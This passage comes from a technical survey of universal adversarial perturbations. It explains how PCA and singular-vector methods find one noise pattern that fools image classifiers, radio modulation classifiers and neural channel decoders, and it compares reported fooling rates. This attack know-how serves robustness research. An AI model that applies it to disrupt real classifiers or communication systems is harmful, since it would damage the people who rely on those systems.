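3. If δ is now longer than 1, scale it back to length 1, then return to step 1 with a new batch.

Multiplying each gradient gᵢ by δ·gᵢ makes opposing gradients point the same way before the algorithm averages them. On average, each pass through step 2 adds ηMδ to δ, which stretches δ most along the top principal component. This is a random-sample version of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix. In the example, if η = 1 and the vector starts 10 degrees above the horizontal, where the other algorithm gets stuck, ten steps with both inputs in the batch bring it to within one degree of the vertical. The starting vector must not be zero, because δ·gᵢ would then be zero for every input.

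The PCA problem isn't concave either, but every local maximum is also a global one. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) proves the equivalent result for PCA written as a minimisation problem. At any eigenvector other than a top one, a small move towards the top eigenvector improves the objective. The horizontal direction in the example is such an eigenvector, so any vertical component, however small, is enough for the algorithm to escape it.

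If the magnitudes start at zero and K = 1, step 2 of the first algorithm sets τᵢ to η₂(δ·gᵢ), unless it clips the result. Without clipping, the algorithm's update of δ matches the PCA update to first order. More inner updates push the magnitudes towards ±ε, so the procedure follows the hard limit more closely but can also get stuck at local maxima.

In Choi and Farnia's experiments, the PCA direction was usually stronger than the one found by the alternating algorithm. On CIFAR-10 with the network VGG-19, it fooled 71.2% of test images, against 46.8% for the alternating algorithm. Both attacks can move inputs either way along one line within the same budget, so the difference comes from how well each algorithm searched for a direction. The alternating algorithm did better against EfficientNet-V2-S on TinyImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet. With both attacks limited to one-fifth of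 the relative budget used on CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on 42.6% of test images, against 33.8% for the PCA direction.

### Memory and step size

For 224-by-224 colour photographs, M has about 22.7 billion entries and would take up roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The PCA algorithm never has to build M, because it needs only δ and the gradients of the current batch. The gradients don't depend on δ, so an attacker can also compute them once and store them. For 10,000 photographs, they take up about 6 gigabytes, and the attacker can find the exact principal component from the 100 million inner products between these gradients.

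Statisticians call the batch-by-batch update Oja's algorithm. Jain, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Streaming PCA*, show that a single pass over the data from a random start can estimate the top eigenvector about as accurately as a calculation with the full matrix. Their guarantee holds with probability above three-quarters, which an attacker can raise by running several copies and combining the results. It also requires step sizes that shrink over time and depend on the eigenvalue gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. *Streaming PCA* (2026), a later paper with the same short title, notes that users rarely know this gap in advance. Choi and Farnia's algorithm uses a constant step size, which is simpler but lets each new batch keep shifting the direction slightly.

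### How many gradients are enough?

To first order, finding the best shared vector is even simpler than PCA, because the attacker only has to average the gradients. However, the average may be mostly noise. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and the true mean has length 0.01. With 10,000 samples, the sampling error of the average is also about 0.01, so the estimated direction is typically about 45 degrees off. PCA can still find a line that the gradients share even if their mean is exactly zero.

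*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* gives a bound on the error of the PCA direction. With n for the number of samples and d for the number of input coordinates, as in the earlier sections (the paper itself writes N and n), the bound is

sin(angle) ≤ (4√2 L²/Δ) √(ln(4d/p)/n)

The angle is between the component computed from the sample and the one for the whole data distribution. L is the maximum gradient length, which matters because one very long gradient can pull the sample component towards its own direction. Here Δ is the eigenvalue gap for the whole distribution. The bound may fail with probability p.

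Halving the error takes four times as many samples, because n appears under a square root. The number of coordinates matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the bound. Even if the gap Δ were L², its highest possible value, a decoder input with 121 coordinates would need about 29,000 samples to guarantee a sine of 0.1 (an angle of about 6 degrees) with 95% probability. A photograph has over 1,200 times as many coordinates but would need only about 52,000 samples. If Δ were one-tenth of L², both sample counts would be 100 times as large.

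The proof bounds the sampling error in the matrix M, then divides by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, because a small error in M can rotate the top eigenvector a lot when that gap is small. This rotation matters little to an attacker who only wants to raise the loss. If the two largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.99, choosing the wrong eigenvector loses only 1% of the objective. *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates* (2026) analyses Oja's algorithm without assuming a gap. It measures how much of the result lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are clearly below the largest one, rather than requiring the algorithm to find one particular eigenvector.

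The decoder bound covers the worst case and can be very loose. With 10,000 photographs and a 5% chance of failure, it guarantees nothing unless Δ is more than about 23% of L². But if one-fifth of the gradients' squared length lies along a common line and the rest is spread evenly over all the other coordinates, a standard random-matrix estimate gives an error of only about one degree.

Real gradients fall somewhere between these cases, and the published results don't show where. Choi and Farnia plotted the singular values of their gradient matrices (the square roots of the eigenvalues of M) and found a unique largest value in each. This rules out an exact tie, but the sample bound depends on the size of the gap.

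### The hard limit on magnitude

PCA solves the problem with a penalty, whereas an attacker with a fixed budget has to respect |τᵢ| ≤ ε. With the gradient-based choice of sign described earlier, the average gain to first order is

(ε/n) Σᵢ |δ·gᵢ|

This sum has absolute values in place of squares. Finding the unit vector that maximises it is called L1-norm principal component analysis, and it is much harder than ordinary principal component analysis.

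*Optimal Algorithms for L1-subspace Signal Processing* (Markopoulos, Karystinos and Pados, 2014) shows that finding the best direction amounts to choosing a plus or minus sign for each gradient. Once the signs are fixed, the best direction points along the sum of the signed gradients, so the attacker needs the signs that make this sum longest. In the two-input example, equal signs give (0.6, 0) and opposite signs give (0, 2). Dividing the lengths of these sums by two gives the gains of 0.3 and 1 found above. With 10,000 inputs, there are 2^10,000 combinations of signs.

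Markopoulos and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the numbers of samples and coordinates both grow, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. They give an exact algorithm for a fixed number of coordinates, but its running time grows as the number of samples raised to the power of the data's rank (the number of independent directions in the data). The gradients of 10,000 photographs can have a rank of 10,000, which would make the algorithm far too slow to use here.

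Markopoulos and colleagues also describe a simple iteration from earlier work, which sets each sign to match the current direction and then sets the direction to that of the new signed sum. They note that the iteration can stop at one of many local maxima, as happens in the example when δ starts near the horizontal. Choi and Farnia's alternating algorithm behaves much like this iteration when the loss is linear and the magnitudes reach their limits.

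NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and approximate solutions are available. *Two Proposals for Robust PCA using Semidefinite Programming* (McCoy and Tropp, 2010) gives a randomised method that comes arbitrarily close to guaranteeing √(2/π), or about 80%, of the best possible sum. Repeating its random step reduces the chance of failure. General-purpose solvers struggle with more than about 100 samples, but the paper also describes a faster technique that usually works. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves that guaranteeing any higher percentage in every case is also NP-hard.

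Ordinary PCA guarantees no such percentage for the hard-limit problem. McCoy and Tropp warn that squaring gives outlying data points too much influence. Suppose 99 inputs have gradients of length 1 along the horizontal, pointing either way, and one input has the gradient (0, 12). The squares add up to 99 horizontally and 144 vertically, so the top principal component is vertical. With a budget of 1 and the sign chosen separately for each input, moving vertically raises the average loss by only 0.12, while moving horizontally raises it by 0.99.

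Image classifiers may well produce such outliers. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's predicted probability for the correct class approaches one, so the longest gradients often belong to images that the network already classifies with low confidence or gets wrong. Raising the loss on an already misclassified image doesn't lower adversarial accuracy.

An attacker can start with the PCA direction and then improve it. Markopoulos and colleagues suggest taking the signs from the ordinary principal component and using them to form a signed sum of the data. This takes one more pass over the gradients and can never lower the sum of absolute values, so under the linear approximation the result is at least as good as the PCA direction, though it may still lead to a local maximum.

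The budget determines how well squares describe the problem. Return to the lower bound αa − βα²/2, where a is the slope along the line, and restore the limit |α| ≤ ε. The best guaranteed gain is

a²/(2β) if |a| ≤ βε, and ε|a| − βε²/2 otherwise

Squares are appropriate for inputs whose best magnitude fits within the budget ε, and absolute values are appropriate for inputs whose best magnitude exceeds it. As ε shrinks, more inputs fall into the second group. The linear approximation is most accurate at very small budgets, but the resulting objective is the sum of absolute values, for which PCA is only a substitute.

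### Longer moves and other norms

At larger budgets, the gradients at the original inputs become a poorer guide. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance along one direction but levels off after half a unit, while along another it rises by 0.3 per unit without levelling off. If every input behaves this way, PCA selects the steeper direction, but at a budget of 5 that direction raises the loss by only 0.5, while the other raises it by 1.5. The PCA algorithm doesn't use ε, so it returns the same direction at every budget. The alternating algorithm recomputes gradients at the moved inputs and could in principle find the better direction.

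Choi and Farnia's main experiments use a budget of 10% of the average L2 norm of the images. They don't report a smoothness constant for their networks, so Proposition 1 can't show how close the PCA direction comes to the best one at that budget. The evidence that it often works well comes from their measured fooling rates, not from the approximation.

The shortcut also requires the L2 norm. Under an L∞ budget, each entry of δ can take any value between −1 and 1. The sum of squared projections is a convex function of δ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every entry is either −1 or 1. A 224-by-224 colour photograph gives 2^150,528 corners. The attacker has to choose a sign for every coordinate instead of for every input, and Bhattiprolu and colleagues show that the two problems are equivalent. Guaranteeing more than about 80% of the best root-mean-square projection is therefore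 NP-hard here too.

If the loss is linear, the best shared vector under the L∞ norm is easy to find by applying FGM's sign step to the mean gradient. Under that norm, a free-form universal perturbation is easier to optimise to first order than a fixed direction.

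## Which other methods reduce a universal attack to one singular vector?

Several other attacks build a universal perturbation from the top singular vector of a matrix. A top right singular vector of a matrix G is a unit vector v that maximizes ‖Gv‖₂. If G is the gradient matrix, each entry of Gv is the slope of the loss along v at one input, and v is the top principal component from the previous section. Researchers were already attacking networks with singular vectors in 2017, five years before Choi and Farnia derived their PCA attack from the fixed-direction problem. The methods differ in the matrix, the norm and the number of samples they use.

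### What goes into the matrix

Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack on radio classifiers uses almost the same matrix as Choi and Farnia's. It computes the loss gradient at each sample input, scales it to length 1 and stacks the results as rows. The scaling keeps a few long gradients from determining the direction. In the earlier example, where one long vertical gradient outweighed 99 short horizontal ones, this method would pick the horizontal line, which is the better choice under a fixed budget. But the scaling also makes an input where the loss barely rises count as much as one where it rises steeply.

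The matrix rows can be attack vectors other than gradients. In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) run a per-input attack on each sample image, scale the resulting vectors to length 1, stack them as rows and take the top singular vector of the matrix. They tried loss gradients, the sign vectors of FGM, and the small perturbations DeepFool uses to cross the decision boundary.

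Khrulkov and Oseledets target a hidden layer instead of the loss. The layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, from which later layers compute the label. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every image coordinate, so a small perturbation v changes the activations by about J(x)v. The attacker looks for one v that makes this change large for all the sample images, expecting the change to carry through the later layers and alter the label. This doesn't require the correct labels. If the loss replaces the hidden layer, J(x) has a single row, the loss gradient, and stacking these rows for all the sample images gives Choi and Farnia's gradient matrix.

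### Fitting the norm to the budget

Khrulkov and Oseledets wanted perturbations for an L∞ budget, so they generalised the singular vector to other norms:

maximise Σᵢ (‖J(xᵢ)v‖_q)^q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1

The solution is a (p,q)-singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, which is the ordinary singular vector when p = q = 2. The attacker sets p to match the norm that bounds the perturbation, so p = ∞ for an L∞ bound. A larger q gives more weight to the largest changes in activations. Suppose one perturbation changes four activations by 3 each, while another changes a single activation by 5. Summing the q-th powers of these changes gives 36 for the first and 25 for the second when q = 2, but about 236,000 and 9.8 million when q = 10. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10 as a smoother substitute for q = ∞, which would count only the largest change.

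They find the vector with a generalised power method, which repeats four steps:

1. Multiply v by the stacked Jacobians to get the change in every activation for every image.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply the result by the transposed Jacobians, which gives one number per image coordinate.
4. For p = ∞, replace each number with its sign to get the new v. For p = 2, scale the vector to length 1 instead.

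With p = ∞, every coordinate of v becomes 1 or −1, so multiplying v by 10 uses the full L∞ budget of 10. The objective is convex in v, so no iteration can lower it, but the method can still stop at a local maximum.

For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets never build it, because automatic differentiation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute the products in steps 1 and 3 directly.

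The best perturbations, computed from 64 images with an L∞ bound of 10, fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. The best layer was the second pooling layer in both VGG networks and the first convolutional layer in ResNet-50. Layers near the input generally worked better than those near the output.

A larger singular value did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate. In VGG-19, one layer after the second pooling layer had a larger singular value than the pooling layer (1,275 against 785), but its perturbation fooled only 33% of images. The objective rewards any large change in the activations, even if it has little effect on the label.

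### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker may prefer to change a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, adapted the power method for this. After step 3, they keep only the largest entries, set the rest to zero and take signs as before. They start with many nonzero entries and gradually reduce the number, because the truncated method converges reliably only from a good starting point.

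They computed each perturbation from 256 images, let it change 5% of the pixels, and compared it with two attacks that can change every pixel. The fooling rates on ImageNet for four of their nine networks were:

| Network | Sparse singular vector | Dense singular vector | Gradient-based universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 94.57% | 50.05% | 17.17% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.11% | 34.25% | 15.53% |
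| ViT base | 52.50% | 26.01% | 17.09% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.22% | 13.49% | 8.22% |

The sparse attack could change each selected pixel by up to the full brightness range, while the two dense attacks had an L∞ budget of 10/255. On a 224-by-224 photograph, changing 5% of the pixels by the full range gives an L2 norm of at least 12,800 on the 0–255 scale, more than three times the 3,880 of a dense perturbation that uses its whole budget. Much of the sparse attack's advantage may therefore come from the larger changes it is allowed to make.

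A second experiment supports this reading. Kuvshinova and colleagues reduced the number of pixels changed by the sparse attack until it fooled about as many images as the dense singular vector. For ResNet-152, that took 0.27% of the pixels. The sparse perturbation's L2 norm is between about 3,000 and 5,100, depending on whether the attack changes one colour value per pixel or all three. The sparse perturbation is harder to compare by eye, but it is not clearly more efficient in L2 terms because the dense perturbation's norm, 3,880, falls within that range.

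The two dense attacks have the same perturbation budget, and the singular vector did better than the gradient-based attack on all nine networks. Kuvshinova and colleagues attribute the weak gradient-based results to the small sample, since that method needs more images than there are classes. The 17% for ResNet-101 is therefore a poor measure of how well a universal perturbation can work with more data.

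But the singular-vector attacks needed a lot of tuning. For the sparse attack, searching over layers, values of q and pixel-block sizes took 765 GPU-hours for the nine networks. The best q was 1 in every case, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had found the highest fooling rate on VGG-19 at about q = 5. The best way to weight the activations seems to depend on the network and on how many pixels the attacker may change.

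### How few images are enough?

On VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets reached a fooling rate of 56% with 16 images. They estimated that a perturbation with a rate of about 60% took one minute to compute from 32 images. In the same setup, the 2016 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%.

Kamath and colleagues also found that small samples were enough. On ImageNet, 64 images worked as well as 128 or 1,024, and on CIFAR-10, 100 images did about as well as 10,000. At an L2 budget of 64, measured on the networks' rescaled inputs, the ImageNet fooling rates were:

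| Network | Gradient rows | FGM sign rows | DeepFool rows | 2016 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 34% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | 38% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 24% | 29% | 28% |

All four attacks used the same 64 images. The singular vector roughly matched the 2016 algorithm and didn't need that algorithm's repeated calls to DeepFool. It was clearly better only on VGG-19 with gradient rows. The sign rows did worst throughout, perhaps because taking signs discards the relative sizes of the gradient entries, which matter under an L2 budget.

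Comparing these rates with those of Khrulkov and Oseledets requires converting the budget to the same scale. Kamath and colleagues give the average L2 norm of an image as 450 and describe the pixel values as lying between 0 and 1. A photograph with 150,528 values in that range can't have a norm above 388, so they probably measured the images after the usual standardisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by about 0.23. If so, their budget of 64 is about 3,700 on the 0–255 scale, close to the 3,880 of Khrulkov and Oseledets' perturbations. At a similar L2 norm, then, the hidden-layer attack fooled VGG-19 on 60% of images, against 38% for the best attack in the table. It also respected an L∞ limit, so its advantage must come mainly from a better choice of vector. Kamath and colleagues point out that Khrulkov and Oseledets had tuned the layer, p and q, while they themselves used the ordinary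 singular vector for simplicity.

Their paper also gives a bound on the number of samples. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the average of uuᵀ over the unit-length attack vectors u. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the average squared cosine of the angle between these vectors and the best common line. Suppose the second eigenvalue is smaller by at least γλ. To find the top vector to within a distance η, ignoring its sign, the attacker needs about

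n = C ln(d)/(λγ²η²)

samples, where C is an unspecified constant and d is the number of coordinates. As in the bound for channel decoders, the number of coordinates enters only through its logarithm. The factor λ in the denominator means that attack vectors close to a common line require fewer samples, for a given γ.

The bound doesn't explain why 64 images were enough. With λ = 0.1, γ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and C = 1, it would require about 48,000 samples for a 224-by-224 photograph. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is weaker than their experiments. An attacker also may not need the exact top vector. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for why top singular vectors work, but does not address this sampling error.

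Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, compute the top singular vector of every linear layer's weight matrix. The weights are the same for all images, so the method needs no image data. They then optimise one perturbation so that the change reaching each layer lines up with that layer's singular vector. The perturbation is therefore a compromise among many singular vectors rather than a single one.

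Under an L∞ budget of 10, this attack fooled VGG-16 on 93.40% of images and VGG-19 on 92.28%, compared with the 52% and 60% from 2017. Each attack uses one fixed vector under the same budget, so the gain comes from a better search. The gain didn't extend to GoogLeNet, where the data-free attack reached 60.42%, below the 2016 algorithm's rate of about 79%. When Yan and Tian tested an attacker who knows only the first half of the network's layers, the fooling rate was still 90.01% on AlexNet but fell to 67.10% on VGG-16.

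### Radio signals and a limit on power

The L2 norm is a natural choice for radio attacks because its square is proportional to the transmitted perturbation's power. Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a network that uses 256 numbers to identify a radio signal's modulation, the scheme by which the signal carries data.

The singular-vector perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy with one-tenth of the signal's power. Its L2 norm was about 32% of the signal's, compared with 4% in the 2016 image experiments. But when the signal has ten times the power of the background noise, the perturbation is only as strong as that noise. Gaussian noise with the same power as the attack did far less damage. It spreads its power over all 256 coordinates, so on average only 1/256 of it lies along any given direction.

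The singular-vector attack also reduced accuracy more than the 2016 algorithm did. With 50 sample signals, it took 0.3 seconds to compute, while the 2016 algorithm took 20.5 to 30.5 seconds. Randomly shifting the perturbation in time, with the end wrapping round to the beginning, barely weakened the attack, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise with the legitimate transmitter. Each shifted copy points in a different direction in input space, so this classifier has many harmful directions.

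Sadeghi and Larsson assumed that the perturbation reaches the receiver unchanged. In practice, the radio channel weakens some coordinates more than others and can shift their phase. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated such a channel in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) and found that low-power attacks that ignore it had almost no effect.

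Reversing the channel's effect wastes power. Suppose the loss gradient at the receiver is (0.6, 0.8) and the channel multiplies the two coordinates by 1 and 0.1. If an attacker with a power limit of 1 compensates for the channel so that the perturbation arrives along the gradient, almost all the power goes into the weak coordinate and the loss rises by only 0.12. Transmitting along (0.6, 0.08) instead concentrates the power on the strong coordinate and raises the loss by 0.61.

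To make their attack universal, Kim and colleagues compute channel-aware perturbations for 40 previously collected signals and take the first principal component. If the attacker knows only the channel's distribution, the attacker draws a random channel for each signal before computing its perturbation. A neural network that compresses and averages the perturbations outperformed the first principal component when the attacker knew the exact channel, but the two performed similarly when the attacker knew only its distribution.

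### One magnitude for every input

The methods that use a single singular vector compare with Choi and Farnia's PCA attack as follows:

| Attack | What the matrix contains | Budget | Sample | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017 | Hidden-layer Jacobians | L∞ | 64 images | shared |
| Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018 | Loss gradients of length 1 | L2 | 50 signals | shared |
| Kamath and colleagues, 2020 | Per-input attack vectors of length 1 | L2 | 64 images | shared |
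| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | Channel-aware attack vectors | L2 | 40 signals | shared |
| Choi and Farnia, 2022 | Loss gradients | L2 | batches of inputs | free, with either sign |
| Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden-layer Jacobians | L∞, few pixels | 256 images | shared |

All of these methods except Choi and Farnia's use a spectral method to find a line, then add the same vector along it to every input. The decomposition doesn't determine which way the vector should point, because v and −v are equally good singular vectors. Khrulkov and Oseledets mention this ambiguity but give no rule for resolving it. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm multiplies whichever vector the software returns by the permitted norm and has no step for choosing the sign.

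The attack can fail if the singular vector has the wrong sign. If 40 of 50 gradients point right and 10 point left, the top singular vector is horizontal, but the software may return it pointing left. Adding that vector to every input would raise the loss on 10 inputs and lower it on 40. The attacker can avoid this by testing both signs on the sample and keeping the better one.

Kamath and colleagues' theorem also depends on the choice of sign. It bounds how much the fooling rate can drop when the attacker replaces per-input vectors with a longer vector along the top singular direction, and its proof chooses plus or minus separately for each input. If all the per-input vectors lie on one line, so that λ = 1, the bound allows no drop. This would not hold for a single shared vector. In the earlier two-class linear example, the per-input vectors lie on one line and fool every input, but a shared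 vector fools at most half. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the experiments, which add the same vector to every image.

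## Does the fixed-direction attack fool more inputs in experiments?

In almost every test Choi and Farnia ran at their main perturbation budget, their fixed direction fooled more images than a gradient-based universal perturbation. Most of this lead remains when every image is moved by the same amount, which makes the attack an ordinary universal perturbation. The lead therefore comes mainly from a better search for the vector, and only a small part comes from varying the amount for each image.

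### Four image collections and six networks

Choi and Farnia attacked six classifiers on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 classes), TinyImageNet and ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 (ResNet-50 on ImageNet), DenseNet-121, CaffeNet, VGG-19 and EfficientNet-V2-S. The budget was 10% of the average L2 norm of the training images. For ImageNet photographs with brightness values from 0 to 255, that is roughly 5,000, or about 13 levels per value if spread evenly. If they measured the norm after standardising the inputs, as is usual, the budget corresponds to only about 2,600.

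Their main attack uses the PCA direction and optimises the magnitude for each test image. The shared-magnitude version adds the same direction to every image at the full budget. They compared both with four other attacks:

- The gradient-based universal perturbation (UAP) maximises the average loss over one shared vector.
- GAP (generative adversarial perturbation) and CDA (cross-domain attack) each train a neural network to generate perturbations.
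- GUAP (generalised universal adversarial perturbation) isn't restricted to adding a vector. It can also warp every image in the same way, shifting its pixels slightly.

The table gives the fooling rates on test images, first for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then averaged over the six networks for each collection.

| Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | TinyImageNet, average |
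|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction, free magnitudes | 96.7% | 94.6% | 79.2% | 91.0% | 98.3% |
| Same direction, shared magnitude | 93.6% | 91.8% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 97.9% |
| Gradient-based UAP | 71.4% | 71.9% | 54.6% | 74.6% | 94.9% |
| GAP | 73.5% | 74.8% | 53.4% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| CDA | 75.2% | 71.7% | 50.2% | 69.0% | 93.0% |
| GUAP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 76.2% | 90.6% | 97.9% |

The attacks are hard to tell apart on TinyImageNet because all of them fool more than 90% of images on average. On the other collections, only GUAP comes close to the fixed direction. It fooled more images than the fixed direction in four of the 24 combinations of network and collection. GUAP applies the same change to every image, so its results show that an attacker can gain about as much from a richer kind of shared change as from a separate magnitude for each image. But GUAP's rates are hard to compare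 with the others at an equal budget, because an L2 budget doesn't restrict warping the way it restricts added noise. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can change brightness values a lot while leaving the picture almost the same to the eye.

### How much do free magnitudes add?

The shared-magnitude version and the gradient-based UAP both add one vector to every image under the same L2 budget. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the shared-magnitude vector fooled 93.6% of images, while the gradient-based one fooled 71.4%. The gradient-based search could in principle have returned the first vector, so the 22-point gap is not due to a difference in what the attacks are allowed to do. The search may have stopped at a poor local maximum, or it may have raised the average loss without changing many labels, as can happen when a few images have very large losses.

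Only the increase from 93.6% to 96.7% isolates the effect of free magnitudes along this direction. Averaged over the six ImageNet networks, the fixed-direction attack's fooling rate is about 23 points higher than the gradient-based UAP's, and free magnitudes account for about three of those points. On CIFAR-10, they account for two of about 25 points.

Older results also suggest that the gradient-based baseline was weak. With an L2 budget of 2,000 on ImageNet, the 2016 algorithm fooled CaffeNet on 85.6% of images and VGG-19 on 84.5%. Choi and Farnia's gradient-based UAP reached only 76.9% and 79.8% on the same architectures, although its budget was larger (either 5,000 or 2,600). The two groups didn't attack the same trained networks, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

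The accuracy and fooling rate reported for this baseline on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34 can't both be right. The paper gives an accuracy of 91.9% before the attack and 49.0% under it, with a fooling rate of 67.2%. Only 8.1% of the images were misclassified before the attack, so at least 40.9% were classified correctly both before and under it. The fooling rate therefore can't exceed 59.1%. If the fooling rate is the wrong figure, the fixed direction's lead on this network is larger than it appears.

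Free magnitudes gave a higher fooling rate than a shared magnitude in 18 of the 24 combinations, a lower rate in five, and the same rate in one. The largest shortfall was on CIFAR-100 with VGG-19, where free magnitudes fooled 87.0% of images and a shared magnitude fooled 91.8%. Free magnitudes still reduced accuracy more in all five cases. In the CIFAR-100 case with VGG-19, accuracy fell to 5.9% with free magnitudes and 7.4% with a shared magnitude.

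The likely reason is that the attacker chooses each magnitude to raise the loss on the correct label. When the network already misclassifies an image, the attack can raise the loss by making the network more confident in the same wrong answer. The predicted label then stays the same, so the image doesn't count towards the fooling rate. VGG-19 misclassified 36.2% of the CIFAR-100 test images before any attack, so this could have affected many images. To change as many labels as possible, an attacker would have to choose the magnitudes for that purpose.

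The CIFAR-10 results also show little of the advantage that free signs have in theory. An attack that pushes every image into one class can fool at most about 90% of the images in a balanced ten-class dataset, which leaves an accuracy of about 10%. Free signs should let the attacker fool more. On the three networks where Choi and Farnia's attack worked best, it fooled 85.4% to 88.4% of images and left an accuracy of 10.3% to 12.6%, close to what pushing every image into one class would achieve. This fits the earlier observation that a network's class scores can be roughly symmetric along a line, so moving either way leads to the same class.

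### Smaller budgets

Choi and Farnia repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with smaller budgets. They compared the PCA direction with the alternating algorithm and the gradient-based UAP. The fooling rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Budget, as a share of the average norm | PCA direction | Alternating algorithm | Gradient-based UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.4% | 80.8% | 59.5% |
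| 5% | 51.1% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The PCA direction's lead over the UAP is widest at the 5% budget, at 38 points, and shrinks to 2.5 points at 2%. At 2%, most CIFAR-10 images are probably too far from any decision boundary along either vector for even a much better direction to fool many more of them. At 5%, the PCA direction reaches the boundary for about half of the images, while the UAP still falls short for most.

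The budget at which the attacks' fooling rates differ depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, the PCA direction fooled ResNet-18 on 25.9% of images even at a budget of 1%, compared with 16.9% for the UAP. The network classified only 51.5% of the clean images correctly, so more of its images probably lie close to a decision boundary.

Tests on network intrusion detectors show a similar pattern. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability against Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intrusion Detection System* (2026) compares several versions of one universal attack. At budgets below 0.06, the detector missed about 28% of intrusions under every version. The full method did better than the others only at larger budgets, so a comparison at a very small budget can make a good optimiser look no better than a poor one.

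PCA fooled more test images than the alternating algorithm in 63 of the 72 combinations of collection, network and budget, even though PCA only approximates the objective that the alternating algorithm maximises directly. Eight of the nine exceptions were on EfficientNet-V2-S.

On CIFAR-10 at the 10% budget, the alternating algorithm averaged a 69.3% fooling rate over the six networks when it could choose a magnitude for each input. The PCA direction averaged 77.2% with one magnitude shared by all inputs. In this case, a better direction helped the attacker more than choosing each magnitude did. Choi and Farnia don't report the shared-magnitude version at smaller budgets, so we can't tell from their data whether choosing each magnitude matters more there.

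They also report fooling rates on the training images. For CaffeNet on CIFAR-100 at a 1% budget, all three attacks had fooling rates of 28.4% to 30.4% on training images but only 3.8% to 11.1% on test images. A single faint pattern is unlikely to overfit tens of thousands of images that badly. The training figures probably include label changes or errors that the attacks didn't cause, so the test figures are the better guide.

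### Decoding noisy transmissions

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* tests the PCA direction on decoders, networks that correct transmission errors. A transmitter encodes a message as a longer codeword and sends each bit of the codeword as +1 or −1. Noise alters these numbers, and the decoder tries to recover the original bits. A codeword, or frame, counts as an error if the decoder gets any of its bits wrong. The paper reports the average number of frames per error, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

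One test attacked ECCT, a decoder built on the transformer architecture used in language models. The error-correcting code encoded 48 message bits as 64 transmitted bits, and the signal-to-noise ratio was 6 dB. The stated limit on the perturbation's size was 0.001 of the received signal's L2 norm.

| Perturbation | Frames per error | Errors per 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 4.5 |
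| Random | 1,700 | 5.9 |
| Gradient-based UAP | 360 | 28 |
| PCA direction, shared magnitude | 150 | 67 |
| FGM, a new vector for each frame | 71 | 141 |
| PGD, a new vector for each frame | 33 | 303 |

The PCA attack caused 2.4 times as many errors as the gradient-based UAP. Both attacks added one vector, computed from 50 batches of samples, to every frame at the same budget, so the gain again comes from better optimisation. The PCA attack also caused more errors on both decoders and all four codes tested at 4 and 5 dB, though often by a smaller margin. On the code in the table at 4 dB, the decoder made one error every 15 frames under the PCA attack and one every 17 under the UAP.

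Averaging gradients may work poorly here because of how the transmitter encodes bits. Raising a received number makes a bit sent as +1 look more certain and a bit sent as −1 look less certain. In random messages, each bit is about equally often +1 and −1, so opposing gradients should largely cancel in the average. PCA squares the gradients, so opposite signs don't cancel and it can still find a damaging line.

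A shared vector along that line would help the decoder on about as many frames as it harms, but it can still raise the total number of errors. If it multiplies the chance of an error by four on half of the frames and divides it by four on the other half, the average chance rises to 2.1 times its original value. With the right sign for each frame, it would rise to four times. By this reasoning, choosing the sign separately for each input should matter more for decoders than it did for photographs, but the study tested only a shared magnitude.

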